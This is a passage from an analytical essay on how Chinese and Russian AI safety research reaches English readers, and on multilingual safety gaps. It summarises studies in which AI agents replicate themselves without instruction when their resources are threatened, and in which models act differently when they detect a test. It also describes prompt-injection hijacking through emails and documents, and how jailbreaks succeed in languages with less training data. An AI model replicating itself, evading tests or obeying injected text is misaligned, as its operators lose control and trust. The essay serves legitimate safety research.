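The definition of safety also greatly affects how many papers are counted. Silva and Oduro class the robustness of image classifiers and other narrow models separately, as "reliability". Under that rule, Chinese work on backdoors in image classifiers and Russian work on protecting intrusion detectors would not count as safety, whatever language it was published in. ETO includes robustness, and its figures imply a world total of about 56,000 articles over six years, about 26 times as many as Silva and Oduro found, although ETO also draws on far more sources. A claim about China's or Russia's share of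 "AI safety research" means little without the definition and the list of sources.

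## Who carries the work into English

The main indexes miss many of these articles, so English-speaking readers depend on people to bring the work to them. Authors do much of this themselves by adding English abstracts, writing separate papers in English or publishing in journals with translated editions. Newsletters, translators and the writers of international reports also help, but they mainly pass on official documents and research that was already in English.

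### Abstracts, translations and English papers

An English abstract is the least an author can provide, and it can leave out a paper's results. The abstract of the founding paper for Russia's trusted AI centre, by Turdakov and colleagues, gives the centre's aims and refers to "intermediate results" without naming any. It doesn't mention that the centre had found 29 errors in PyTorch and TensorFlow.

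This paper also has a complete English translation because *Doklady*, the Russian Academy of Sciences journal that published it, has an English edition. The portal Math-Net.Ru lists both versions.

| | Russian version | English version |
|---|---|---|
| Journal | *Doklady* of the Academy: Mathematics, Informatics, Control Processes | *Doklady Mathematics* |
| Year | 2022 | 2022 |
| Volume | 508 | 106, supplement 1 |
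| Pages | 13–18 | S9–S13 |

The journal accepted the Russian text on 1 November 2022 and the English version is dated the same year, so the translation apparently took little time. The English version is still easy to miss because the journal's English name omits "informatics", which leaves someone looking for research on AI security little reason to browse it. The volume and page numbers also differ between the two versions, so a reader with only the Russian reference has to search by title or go through Math-Net.Ru.

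Whether an article is translated in full depends on the journal, not on how useful the article would be abroad. *Doklady* published the founding paper, an overview of a programme, in a section for the results of state-funded AI centres. *Automation and Remote Control*, the English edition of another Russian journal, published an article in 2024 on attacks on models built with PyTorch. A better experiment in a journal without an English edition may only ever have its abstract translated.

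Some Chinese teams wrote their own English papers instead, including the teams behind the JADE test and the million-query test of ChatGPT and other models. Both posted the English paper before the Chinese one. But each team decides whether to write a second paper, and not every useful study gets one.

Software can carry results without any translation, as the Russian centre's patches to PyTorch and TensorFlow do.

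An idea can also reach English without the text that introduced it. In a 2024 speech, Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed that capability and safety should rise together, so that a model stays on a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. In *Nathan Goes to China*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about a July 2026 trip, host Nathan Labenz treats this as the organising idea of Chinese AI safety. The podcast's notes report no official English version of the speech. But the laboratory has used the idea in English papers, including one with "AI-45" in its title about a model called SafeWork-R1.

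### Newsletters and translation services

Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* is probably the closest thing in English to a regular guide to Chinese safety research. Issue 23, from November 2025, summarises five technical papers by Chinese researchers and lists eight more. All 13 have English titles, and the newsletter labels most of the shorter entries as arXiv preprints.

One of the five, from South China University of Technology, describes a defence for open-weight models, which attackers can retrain to answer harmful questions. Developers first train the model to answer these questions with something harmless and irrelevant, such as how to make coffee. If an attacker then retrains it on harmful answers, the model loses its general ability to follow instructions and is of little use to the attacker. The researchers report that this worked better than other defences on several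 tests.

Another of the five, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested whether agents copy themselves without being told to. In one scenario the system was overloaded, and in the other the agent was about to lose some of its computing resources. The test separated four steps:

1. The agent recognises that its situation calls for action.
2. It forms the intention to replicate.
3. It makes a working copy.
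4. It checks that the copy has achieved the goal.

More than half of the 21 models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled replication. Chinese-language surveys mostly omit this subject, so people who read only the newsletter will get a very different picture of Chinese research from those who read only the journals.

The editors also use sources in Chinese. Issue 23 has seven items on policy and expert opinion, including coverage of a revised law, a standard from TC260 and an interview with a researcher at a security think tank. The item closest to a journal article on robustness is an essay in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, by the dean of computer science at Beijing University of Technology. It discusses adversarial examples, poisoned training data and backdoors, and recommends adversarial training. Concordia included it partly because the newspaper is influential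 among officials, an advantage that a more detailed article in a computing journal wouldn't have.

Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter, ChinAI, and readers vote on what he should translate. For issue 343 they chose CAICT's 2025 governance report by a wide margin. That issue presents the first half of the report, and Ding asked for volunteers to help translate the whole text.

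Ding checks the claims he translates, which an automatic translation would not do. The CAICT report warns about KawaiiGPT, a free tool for criminals, but Ding pointed to another analysis that found such tools technically unimpressive. He also suspected that CAICT had confused Western chess with Chinese chess in an anecdote about two chatbots.

At Georgetown University, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translates whole documents, and the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has a tool, Scout, that summarises Chinese-language news and commentary. The editors' picks in ETO's *Big wins for Qwen and open-source* (2026), which cover 29 January to 9 March 2026, include two CSET translations, both of official plans, and 27 Scout summaries of press articles. Fifteen of the summaries are of articles from one electronics website, EEFocus. The subjects include chips, rockets, drones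 and a lawsuit over tariffs, but not AI safety research.

Sorting the items in these three issues, without their lists of recommended reading, gives the following result.

| Issue | Policy, news and opinion | Technical papers in English | Articles from Chinese-language journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI, issue 23 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| ChinAI, issue 343 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ETO, Scout picks, volume 27 | 29 | 0 | 0 |

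None of the 50 items comes from a Chinese-language research journal. Three issues are too few to rule out an occasional exception, and Scout's full feed is larger than its editors' picks. The headlines of more recent issues of Concordia AI's newsletter don't suggest a change. The 12 published from May to October 2026 are mostly about diplomacy, regulation, open-weight models and Concordia's own reports. One mentions how DeepSeek reduces cheating by agents, but none mentions a journal article. Headlines don't list everything in an issue, so they are weaker evidence than the table.

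The editors' choices are reasonable, because a translator who has time for one document will help more people with a CAICT report that may shape regulation than with a survey of mostly English papers. More is lost when the few original studies that exist only in Chinese go untranslated, and nobody involved seems to have the job of finding them.

Political importance also affects how quickly something reaches English. When Xi Jinping opened Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, Matt Sheehan published a full translation of the speech with 29 footnotes, dated the same day. A couple of days earlier, Tsinghua University had launched an AI safety hub in Beijing. The Cognitive Revolution searched in English and Chinese and found no English coverage of the launch, only Tsinghua's own announcement in Chinese.

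Some research has no written version to translate. At an event connected with the Shanghai conference, Labenz saw a presentation on models built from many smaller networks, called experts. The researchers proposed confining dangerous knowledge to particular experts, which an operator could then remove or switch off. Labenz thought this was essentially the same idea as recent work by the company AE Studio with Anthropic. The podcast's notes mention no paper on it in either language, so foreigners who weren't in the room would have to rely on his account.

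All three services cover China. For Russia, law firms and news agencies do some of the same work. They published English summaries of the 2026 AI law for clients and subscribers who need to know the rules, but they have no comparable reason to summarise an experiment on jailbreaks. To follow the research, a reader who doesn't know Russian has to rely mainly on translated editions, the English pages of sites such as Math-Net.Ru, and papers that Russian authors write in English.

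### International reports

International reports could bring national research to a wider audience, because their writers aim to summarise knowledge from around the world. Two of the most prominent came out in 2026, and Chinese experts took part in both.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) had an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The countries listed include China and Ukraine but not Russia. Two of the 24 senior advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are at Tsinghua, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was in the writing group. The 18 companies that reviewed the text include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and South Korea's Naver, but no Chinese or Russian company.

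China had a larger role in the second report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out an agenda that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped prepare. Five of the 14 steering committee members, including Zhou Bowen, work at Chinese organisations, and one of the three lead writers is at Concordia AI. Other contributors came from CAICT, Fudan University, Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group. The contributor list includes no Russian institution.

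This participation brings Chinese research into the reports, but mostly research written in English. At least 241 of the 273 references in the main Singapore report are in English. They include four arXiv papers from a Fudan team that studies whether models copy themselves or behave differently when they detect a test. Pan Xudong, a member of that team, also contributed to the report.

The companion report on agents cites sources in Chinese, so language can't be the whole reason why Chinese journals are missing. At least five of its 124 references have Chinese titles: two TC260 documents, a warning about OpenClaw from a platform run by the industry ministry, and two Tencent web pages. None of the five is a journal article. The writers probably turned to Chinese sources for rules and products that nobody had described as well in English, and expected to find the research itself on arXiv.

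The reference list of the *International AI Safety Report* gives a similar impression, though on less evidence. References 22 to 115 include one page in Chinese, ByteDance's description of a model, and a survey of AI agents from *Science China Information Sciences*. That journal is the English-language sister journal of *Scientia Sinica Informationis*, which published the Xi'an Jiaotong survey of jailbreaks in Chinese. These references mostly support the introductory chapter on how AI systems work, and those for the chapters on attacks and safeguards could be different.

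Experts can also contribute knowledge through meetings and comments that don't appear in a reference list. Bengio and colleagues could have learned something this way from people who read Chinese journals, and so could Casper and Mindermann. Russia has no listed participants in the Singapore report and no named nominee on the other report's panel, so it probably lacks even this informal route.

### From English into Chinese and Russian

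Chinese and Russian specialists put a lot of effort into following work in English. ChinAI notes that CAICT's governance report, for example, cites a German research centre's paper on jailbreaks, an international list of the ten most serious weaknesses in language model applications, and Stanford University's AI Index. A report by Tencent's research institute had already used the same list of weaknesses. Ding concludes that Chinese scholars and policymakers are "very plugged into" developments abroad.

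According to The Cognitive Revolution, one large Chinese technology company has automated the task with an AI agent that surveys American discussion of AI safety and writes the company a daily report. Labenz, the podcast's host, heard this under a rule that prevents him from naming the company or his source, so others can't easily check it. The claim is plausible, since such an agent is now cheap to set up.

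At the launch of Tsinghua's safety hub, speakers named Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI as models to follow. Their slides cited research by the American organisations METR and Redwood Research and by Britain's AI Security Institute. Chinese researchers follow mainly the technical research, without much of the culture around it. A professor who had published extensively on AI safety told Labenz that people didn't read *AI 2027*, a widely discussed American scenario, because it was "too political". The professor was also surprised to hear that Americans sit over lunch comparing their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe.

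In Russia, the information security department at Moscow State University compiles a digest of world news on AI and cybersecurity. It appears in the Moscow journal that published three of Maloyan's articles. Ten issues appeared between September 2025 and September 2026, each covering incidents, regulation and new research.

The research section of the digest's tenth issue has eight items, all about work in English. They include a draft evaluation method from NIST, a paper on how European law applies to agents, and a study of why models confuse instructions from different sources. Another section reports a British organisation's count of 1,664 incidents in 2026 in which people lost some control over an AI system. The official Russian research programme includes little on loss of control, but the digest does cover it.

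The digest also contains Russian news that would interest people abroad. The tenth issue reports that the technology company Yandex has proposed a secret set of test tasks for checking whether AI systems respect "spiritual and moral values". The digest criticises the secrecy because developers will have to learn their results, which will reveal what the test contains. It recommends developing ways to produce new tests, so that testing can continue even if one set leaks. Evaluators in any country face this problem, whatever they think of the values. The English abstract describes only how the digest is organised, so readers who don't know Russian learn none of this from it.

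The compilers believe they have the most complete collection of Russian-language work on the subject, but they still ask readers to send links to new publications, especially Russian ones they may have missed. A foreign researcher is therefore unlikely to find everything. All eight works with Russian titles in the issue's reference list are by the digest's compiler and colleagues, which may mean that few others write on the subject in Russian or that other people's articles are hard to find.

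### Does attention run one way?

Labenz contrasts the Chinese company's daily report with the lack of English coverage of the Tsinghua launch, and concludes that Chinese work gets little attention in English. This is largely true of writing in Chinese and Russian. The Chinese and Russian papers on attacks overwhelmingly cite English-language sources, while the 50 newsletter items include no article from a Chinese-language journal.

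It is much less true of Chinese research as a whole. Concordia AI publishes its newsletter in English, and its risk-monitoring platform compares 47 frontier models in both languages. The Singapore report cites the Fudan team's work, and Chinese experts helped choose its priorities. Counting references by language would make almost all the attention seem to go to English-language work, because a Fudan paper on arXiv counts as English. Counting by the authors' country would give China a bigger share, though probably still much less than the United States.

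The claim fits Russia better. Russian specialists follow American, British and European work closely, but the Singapore report lists no contributors from Russian institutions, and the newsletters described here don't cover Russia. Translated journals and the patches to PyTorch are exceptions, but they fall far short of the steady supply of summaries that English readers get about China.

Some of the imbalance is justified, because most of the methods that Chinese and Russian authors discuss first appeared in English, but it is harder to defend ignoring original tests on Chinese or Russian text.

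Chinese organisations also do much of the work of bringing Chinese research into English. If Concordia AI closed, English readers would lose their most regular summaries of that research, and no Western organisation described here does quite the same job. An English-speaking laboratory could set up its own agent to read Chinese journals, but it would have more trouble with access, because CNKI appears to have tightened its restrictions on overseas users, while American safety discussion is mostly free on the open web.

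## What the language gap costs

Critics usually attribute four problems to the language gap. Useful findings may never reach foreign readers, outsiders may misjudge how seriously China and Russia take AI safety, models may be less safe in languages other than English, and researchers may repeat each other's work under different names. The evidence is strongest for models being less safe in other languages, although unread journals explain only a small part of that problem.

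### Lost findings

The *Journal of Software* test of ChatGPT on altered Chinese text is still the clearest example of a finding available only in Chinese. Its results have lost most of their value because the model is obsolete, but the team's automatic fluency score should stay useful for longer.

Good Russian examples are harder to find because even Maloyan's articles in Russian journals are almost certainly in English. The defences in both countries' journals are mostly methods from English papers, or variations on them, so someone who reads only English probably misses little.

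Cheap machine translation can now turn a Chinese article into readable English in minutes, but finding the article is harder. Even Jeffrey Ding, who reads Chinese, missed CAICT's coding tests when he checked on three Chinese safety benchmarks for ChinAI's *Abandoned?* in 2025.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a foreign researcher has a 10% chance of finding a relevant article, a 70% chance of getting hold of it once found, and a 50% chance of then being able to read it. The chance of using the article is 3.5%. Perfect translation would raise that to 7%, but raising the chance of finding the article to 50% would raise it to 17.5%.

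Researchers in other sciences have measured what reviews lose when they include only English-language papers. *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity* (Amano et al., 2021) screened 419,679 papers in 16 languages and found 1,234 relevant studies in languages other than English, compared with 4,412 in English. An English-only review would therefore have missed 22% of the total. The non-English studies expanded the geographical area covered by evidence by 12–25% and the number of species by 5–32%, though their designs tended to be weaker.

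Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2020) reported that excluding non-English publications did not change the conclusions of the medical reviews they examined. But Egger and colleagues (1997) had found that German-speaking researchers were more likely to publish clinical trials in English when the results were statistically significant. In trials by the same researchers, the main result was significant in 62% of the English articles and 35% of the German ones.

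The conservation result probably applies to tests in Chinese or Russian, because they cover something that English tests don't. It applies less well to general defences, because a researcher in any country can discover that a filter fails on long messages, whereas a frog that lives only in Japan has to be studied there.

If AI researchers behave like the German-speaking doctors, the national journals should contain more reports of defences that didn't work. These would be valuable, because a review that includes only successes will overrate every defence. Nobody seems to have checked whether they do. The Chinese and Russian articles on new methods mostly report high success rates, which is a reason to doubt that the journals contain many reports of failure.

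### Misjudged countries

The standfirst of Thorbecke's (2026) Bloomberg column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, describes safety as "becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat as a sideshow", which implies that the industry has treated it as one until now.

There is good evidence of this for companies. China Economic Review reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. Only 31 releases had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to a specific model, and only nine had one by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. For the other 13, the developer disclosed something about safety but gave no result for the model itself.

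The count gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship, so a company that releases a model in six sizes and publishes tests only for the largest would score one out of six. It also covers only Chinese developers, so it can't show whether American ones do better.

The language gap explains very little of this lack of published results, since many of these companies want foreign developers to use their models and already publish technical reports in English. But "no published result" can mean several things, only some of which involve language.

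| What happened | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ran a test | Impossible to tell from outside | Independent tests |
| A company tested and kept the results | Tests on the question banks that TC260 requires | Disclosure |
| A tester published results without naming the models | Many of CAICT's results | Names |
| A journal published results that indexes lack | Articles in Chinese core journals | Open records |
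| Researchers published results only in Chinese | The *Journal of Software* test of ChatGPT | Translation |

Companies presumably have some unpublished results from the tests that regulators require. But those tests mostly use plain questions and check for forbidden content, so the results may be of little use for understanding attacks or severe risks.

Outsiders can fill some of the gaps by testing models themselves, without knowing Chinese. Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu, reported no results on agent security benchmarks for its GLM-5.2 model. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, selected the most effective of 31 public attacks for each situation and measured how often these attacks hijacked the model through emails, calendar events and documents.

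The claim that AI safety is a sideshow in China is much weaker for universities than for companies, and Concordia AI's counts of Chinese frontier safety papers, published in English, are enough to show this. Counts that miss Chinese-language journals understate China's total, but people who conclude that China neglects the subject have usually made the bigger mistake of judging universities by what companies publish.

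Government statements cause similar confusion. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) describes how China's foreign ministry dismissed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow frontier AI development as "fearmongering". In the same month, Xi Jinping said in Washington that AI must stay under human control. English-language media reported both statements. A government can oppose an American executive's plan for a slowdown and still fund safety research, and a better translation would not settle how much weight Xi's statement deserves.

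The language gap matters more for Russia because, without a database like Concordia's, an outsider can't tell whether Russian researchers ignore loss of control or write about it somewhere obscure.

### Safeguards that work best in English

In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024. All came from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main international body for research on language and computing. Of the papers from 2024, 118 studied only English and 35 studied other languages. Even Chinese received about a tenth as much attention as English.

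About half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied. A reader who learns that a filter blocks 95% of attacks may therefore assume that the figure applies to every language.

Yong and colleagues counted the languages researchers study, not the languages they write in. An English paper about a model's behaviour in Russian therefore helps to close the gap, but a Chinese survey of English experiments doesn't. The review covered international venues, so it missed any tests published only in Chinese or Russian journals, and the real imbalance is probably a little smaller than it found.

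*SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of open safety datasets, found a clear lack of datasets in languages other than English. Developers therefore have little material for testing a safeguard before they offer a model in another language.

A safeguard tested in English can fail in other languages because models learn languages and safety at different stages. A model first trains on text in many languages and becomes able to answer questions in all of them. Developers do most of the safety training later, mainly with English examples. Some of what the model learns about refusing carries over to other languages, but often less than its ability to answer does.

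*MPO* (2025) uses a "reward gap" to measure how strongly a model favours a safe answer over an unsafe one. The researchers translated 100 safety questions into several languages and tested three models on them. The gap was smaller in languages with less training data, and where it was smaller, the models tended to resist attacks less well.

Suppose a model is 100 times as likely to give the safe answer as the unsafe one in English, but only three times as likely in another language. A misleading input that multiplies the odds of the unsafe answer by ten leaves the safe answer ten times as likely as the unsafe one in English, but makes the unsafe answer more than three times as likely as the safe one in the other language. The model might have passed a test with plain questions in both languages.

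In the same experiment, English counts as the dominant language of Llama and Gemma, while both English and Chinese count as dominant for Alibaba's Qwen. Whether Chinese speakers get weaker protection therefore depends partly on which company's model they use, and a test of Llama in Chinese is weak evidence of how well Qwen's protections work in Chinese.

More safety training in the weaker language doesn't always reduce harmful answers. *The Language Barrier* (2024) reports that training a model on translated safety examples reduced them when the language had plenty of data but hardly helped when it had little. A model that barely learned a language in its initial training probably can't learn much about safety in it later.

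That is fairly good news for Chinese and Russian, which both have a lot of training text. The most alarming results come from other languages. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which harmful requests got through GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time in low-resource languages, compared with less than 15% in high-resource ones. GPT-4 is long obsolete, so these percentages don't describe current models. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) cites another test, in which safety scores were 55.85% in Chinese and 46.15% in Swahili.

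Chinese speakers still faced a safety gap. *All Languages Matter* (2023) introduced XSafety, a test of 28,000 items in ten languages, including Chinese and Russian. The paper includes a case where a model answered safely in English but not in Chinese. ChatGPT had the most trouble with questions that don't sound violent but take common sense to recognize as dangerous. A filter that looks for dangerous words would miss these in any language.

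The researchers also found some evidence that safety training in English carries over to other languages. English tests are therefore informative about those languages, but they can't replace tests in them.

A simple alternative would be to translate every message into English and check the translation. According to research that Lemofouet and colleagues review, this detects abusive language better than multilingual classifiers do in most low-resource languages. But a team in Singapore found that translated training data made its local filter worse. Translation probably works well for plain statements and badly for slang, which is where filters most often misclassify messages.

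### Tests written in Chinese and Russian

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them on safety. All but two cover languages other than English. Native speakers wrote all the material for only eight, and 25 mixed native, translated and machine-written text. The reviewers gave each benchmark up to 18 points for qualities such as local relevance and clear reporting, and none scored above 14. Small differences in score are not meaningful, because two raters gave the same score only 51% of the time, although 92% of their scores were within a point of each other.

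They also criticise benchmarks that report one average for all languages. If a model refuses 98% of harmful requests in nine languages and 60% in the tenth, its average is 94.2%. A company could publish that figure truthfully while giving speakers of the tenth language very poor protection.

In *Beyond English and Evasion*, Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao (2026) took the native-language approach for Chinese. A native Mandarin speaker wrote all 1,897 prompts by hand, using disguises that depend on Chinese spelling, slang and internet culture. So far, 1,544 prompts have complete labels for whether a model should refuse, answer normally, or redirect the user. Redirecting someone in distress, for example, means acknowledging what they have said and pointing them to professional help.

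| Subject | Fully labelled | Refuse | Redirect | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and violence | 147 | 40 | 31 | 76 |
| Drugs and illegal trade | 501 | 501 | 0 | 0 |
| Fraud | 499 | 303 | 159 | 37 |
| Satire | 397 | 0 | 397 | 0 |
| Total | 1,544 | 844 | 587 | 113 |

The harmless prompts are a strength. In one, the writer describes punching a pillow to relieve stress and spells part of the word for "pillow" in Latin letters. A filter that treated all unusual spelling as evasion would wrongly block this prompt, and a translated English test would not reveal the mistake.

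The benchmark's labels depend heavily on the subject. A program that used only the subject could refuse all prompts on drugs and fraud, redirect all satire, and answer everything on self-harm and violence. It would match the label in 1,277 of 1,544 cases (83%) while answering 40 dangerous requests. Users of the benchmark should therefore report results for each subject separately, as Zaghouani and colleagues recommend.

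The satire label is also debatable. These prompts ask for disguised comment on public affairs, and the researchers agree that they are harmless. But a model that writes the requested political fable gets the answer wrong, because the label requires it to redirect the user. Some developers would call that redirection an unnecessary refusal.

Zaghouani and colleagues haven't tested any models yet, so their claim that English safety training fails on disguised Chinese is still a hypothesis for this dataset. They also acknowledge that one undergraduate wrote all the prompts and that the second annotator checked the labels instead of assigning them independently, so nobody can calculate how often two people would agree.

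The three researchers work at Northwestern University in Qatar, and their paper is in English. Chinese groups have also used English-language papers to present major safety tests in Chinese, including Tsinghua's SafetyBench questions. The supply of such tests therefore depends less on the national journals than one might expect.

There are fewer safety benchmarks for Russian. XSafety includes it as one of ten languages. The single-language safety benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's collection cover Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English and Polish, but not Russian. Mustafa and Wu searched international conferences, preprint servers and technical reports, so they would probably have missed a benchmark published in a Russian journal.

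The closest counterpart may be *Qorgau* (Goloburda and colleagues, 2025), a safety dataset in Kazakh and Russian. It reflects conditions in Kazakhstan, where many people speak both languages. The paper about it is in English. SLAVA, the large Russian-built test, is no substitute because it doesn't cover subjects such as fraud.

### Repeated work and different terms

Chinese researchers follow English-language work closely, so they have little excuse for repeating it by accident. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes a tour of Chinese AI companies, during which a researcher who trains agents said that the team looked partly to Western organisations such as METR for guidance on safety. One engineer wrote instructions for a coding assistant in English.

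The language gap makes English-speaking researchers more likely to repeat Chinese work without knowing it. The Shanghai presentation on confining dangerous knowledge to removable experts may be an example, but one resemblance can't show how common this is. AI teams also regularly have the same idea at the same time when there is no language barrier between them.

Repetition also has benefits, because engineers have better reason to trust a defence that works on Llama in Moscow and on Qwen in Hangzhou than one that a single team has tried once. It is wasteful when neither team knows about the other and so nobody compares the results. Researchers can also repeat each other's work within a single language, as the many overlapping Chinese surveys of jailbreaks show.

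Different terms make test results harder to compare. A Chinese company can report that its chatbot refused 95% of the questions it should refuse, and a foreign company can report that 5% of attacks on its chatbot succeeded. The figures are not equivalent if the first comes from plain questions, some of them political, and the second from deliberate attempts to trick the model. Zhou Bowen hopes countries will recognise each other's test results, which would require them to agree on what each score measures.

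Diplomats may run into this problem soon. Lee reports that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both a stolen model and a model that acts against its operator, which would require very different responses from the two governments. A written list of examples would help more than debating the right translation.

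### Remedies and their limits

Authors can fix part of the problem with better abstracts. An English abstract should give the main result, the models, and the language of the test data, and use both "safety" and "security" if the article covers both. English-speaking authors should also name the language they tested. An abstract helps a foreign reader decide whether to translate the rest of the article, though it can't show whether an experiment was sound.

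Registering more DOIs alone would achieve less. Wanfang already lists about 7.2 million DOIs for articles in the 1,987 core journals that Zhang and colleagues studied, but only 27% of OpenAlex's records for these journals include one. The main obstacle is still the lack of bulk access to the records of the two Chinese DOI agencies. Some journals also register the same article with both agencies, which gives it two DOIs instead of one.

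Zhang and colleagues want the agencies to coordinate and OpenAlex to show whether an empty field means that an article has no reference list or that the software couldn't find it. OpenAlex could make the second change without China's cooperation. The change wouldn't add missing articles, but it would make analysts less likely to mistake missing data for missing research.

A subscription to CNKI or Wanfang would help a reviewer, who needs only dozens of articles. The reviewer should search by the names of techniques, and a language model can do the first screening. Lemofouet and colleagues checked the papers their model had rejected and found none they needed, but those papers were all in English. A team that screens Chinese or Russian abstracts should therefore repeat the check on a sample. Someone who knows the language should also read the few articles that could change a conclusion.

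Developers can improve protection outside English without waiting for better indexes. Mustafa and Wu recommend testing by native speakers, reporting results separately for each language, and giving equal attention to harmless messages that a filter blocks. Hiring native speakers costs more than machine translation, and their slang goes out of date, so developers would have to keep paying for new material.

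Sharing more research also spreads more attacks. Translators can reduce the danger by focusing on defences, failure rates and test designs, and leaving out working prompts. The added risk is probably modest for articles already free online, since attackers can use machine translation too. It is greater for a large set of ready-made prompts, which someone could use to train a harmful model.

Zaghouani and colleagues release their dataset only to researchers who fill in a form and agree not to use it to make models more dangerous. They also withhold the prompts for specific harmful procedures, although they include a few milder ones about drugs and fraud in their article. The form won't stop someone determined to lie, but it lets other researchers check the work. Researchers can't check the two ISP RAS articles on jailbreaks this way, because the articles don't link to their data.
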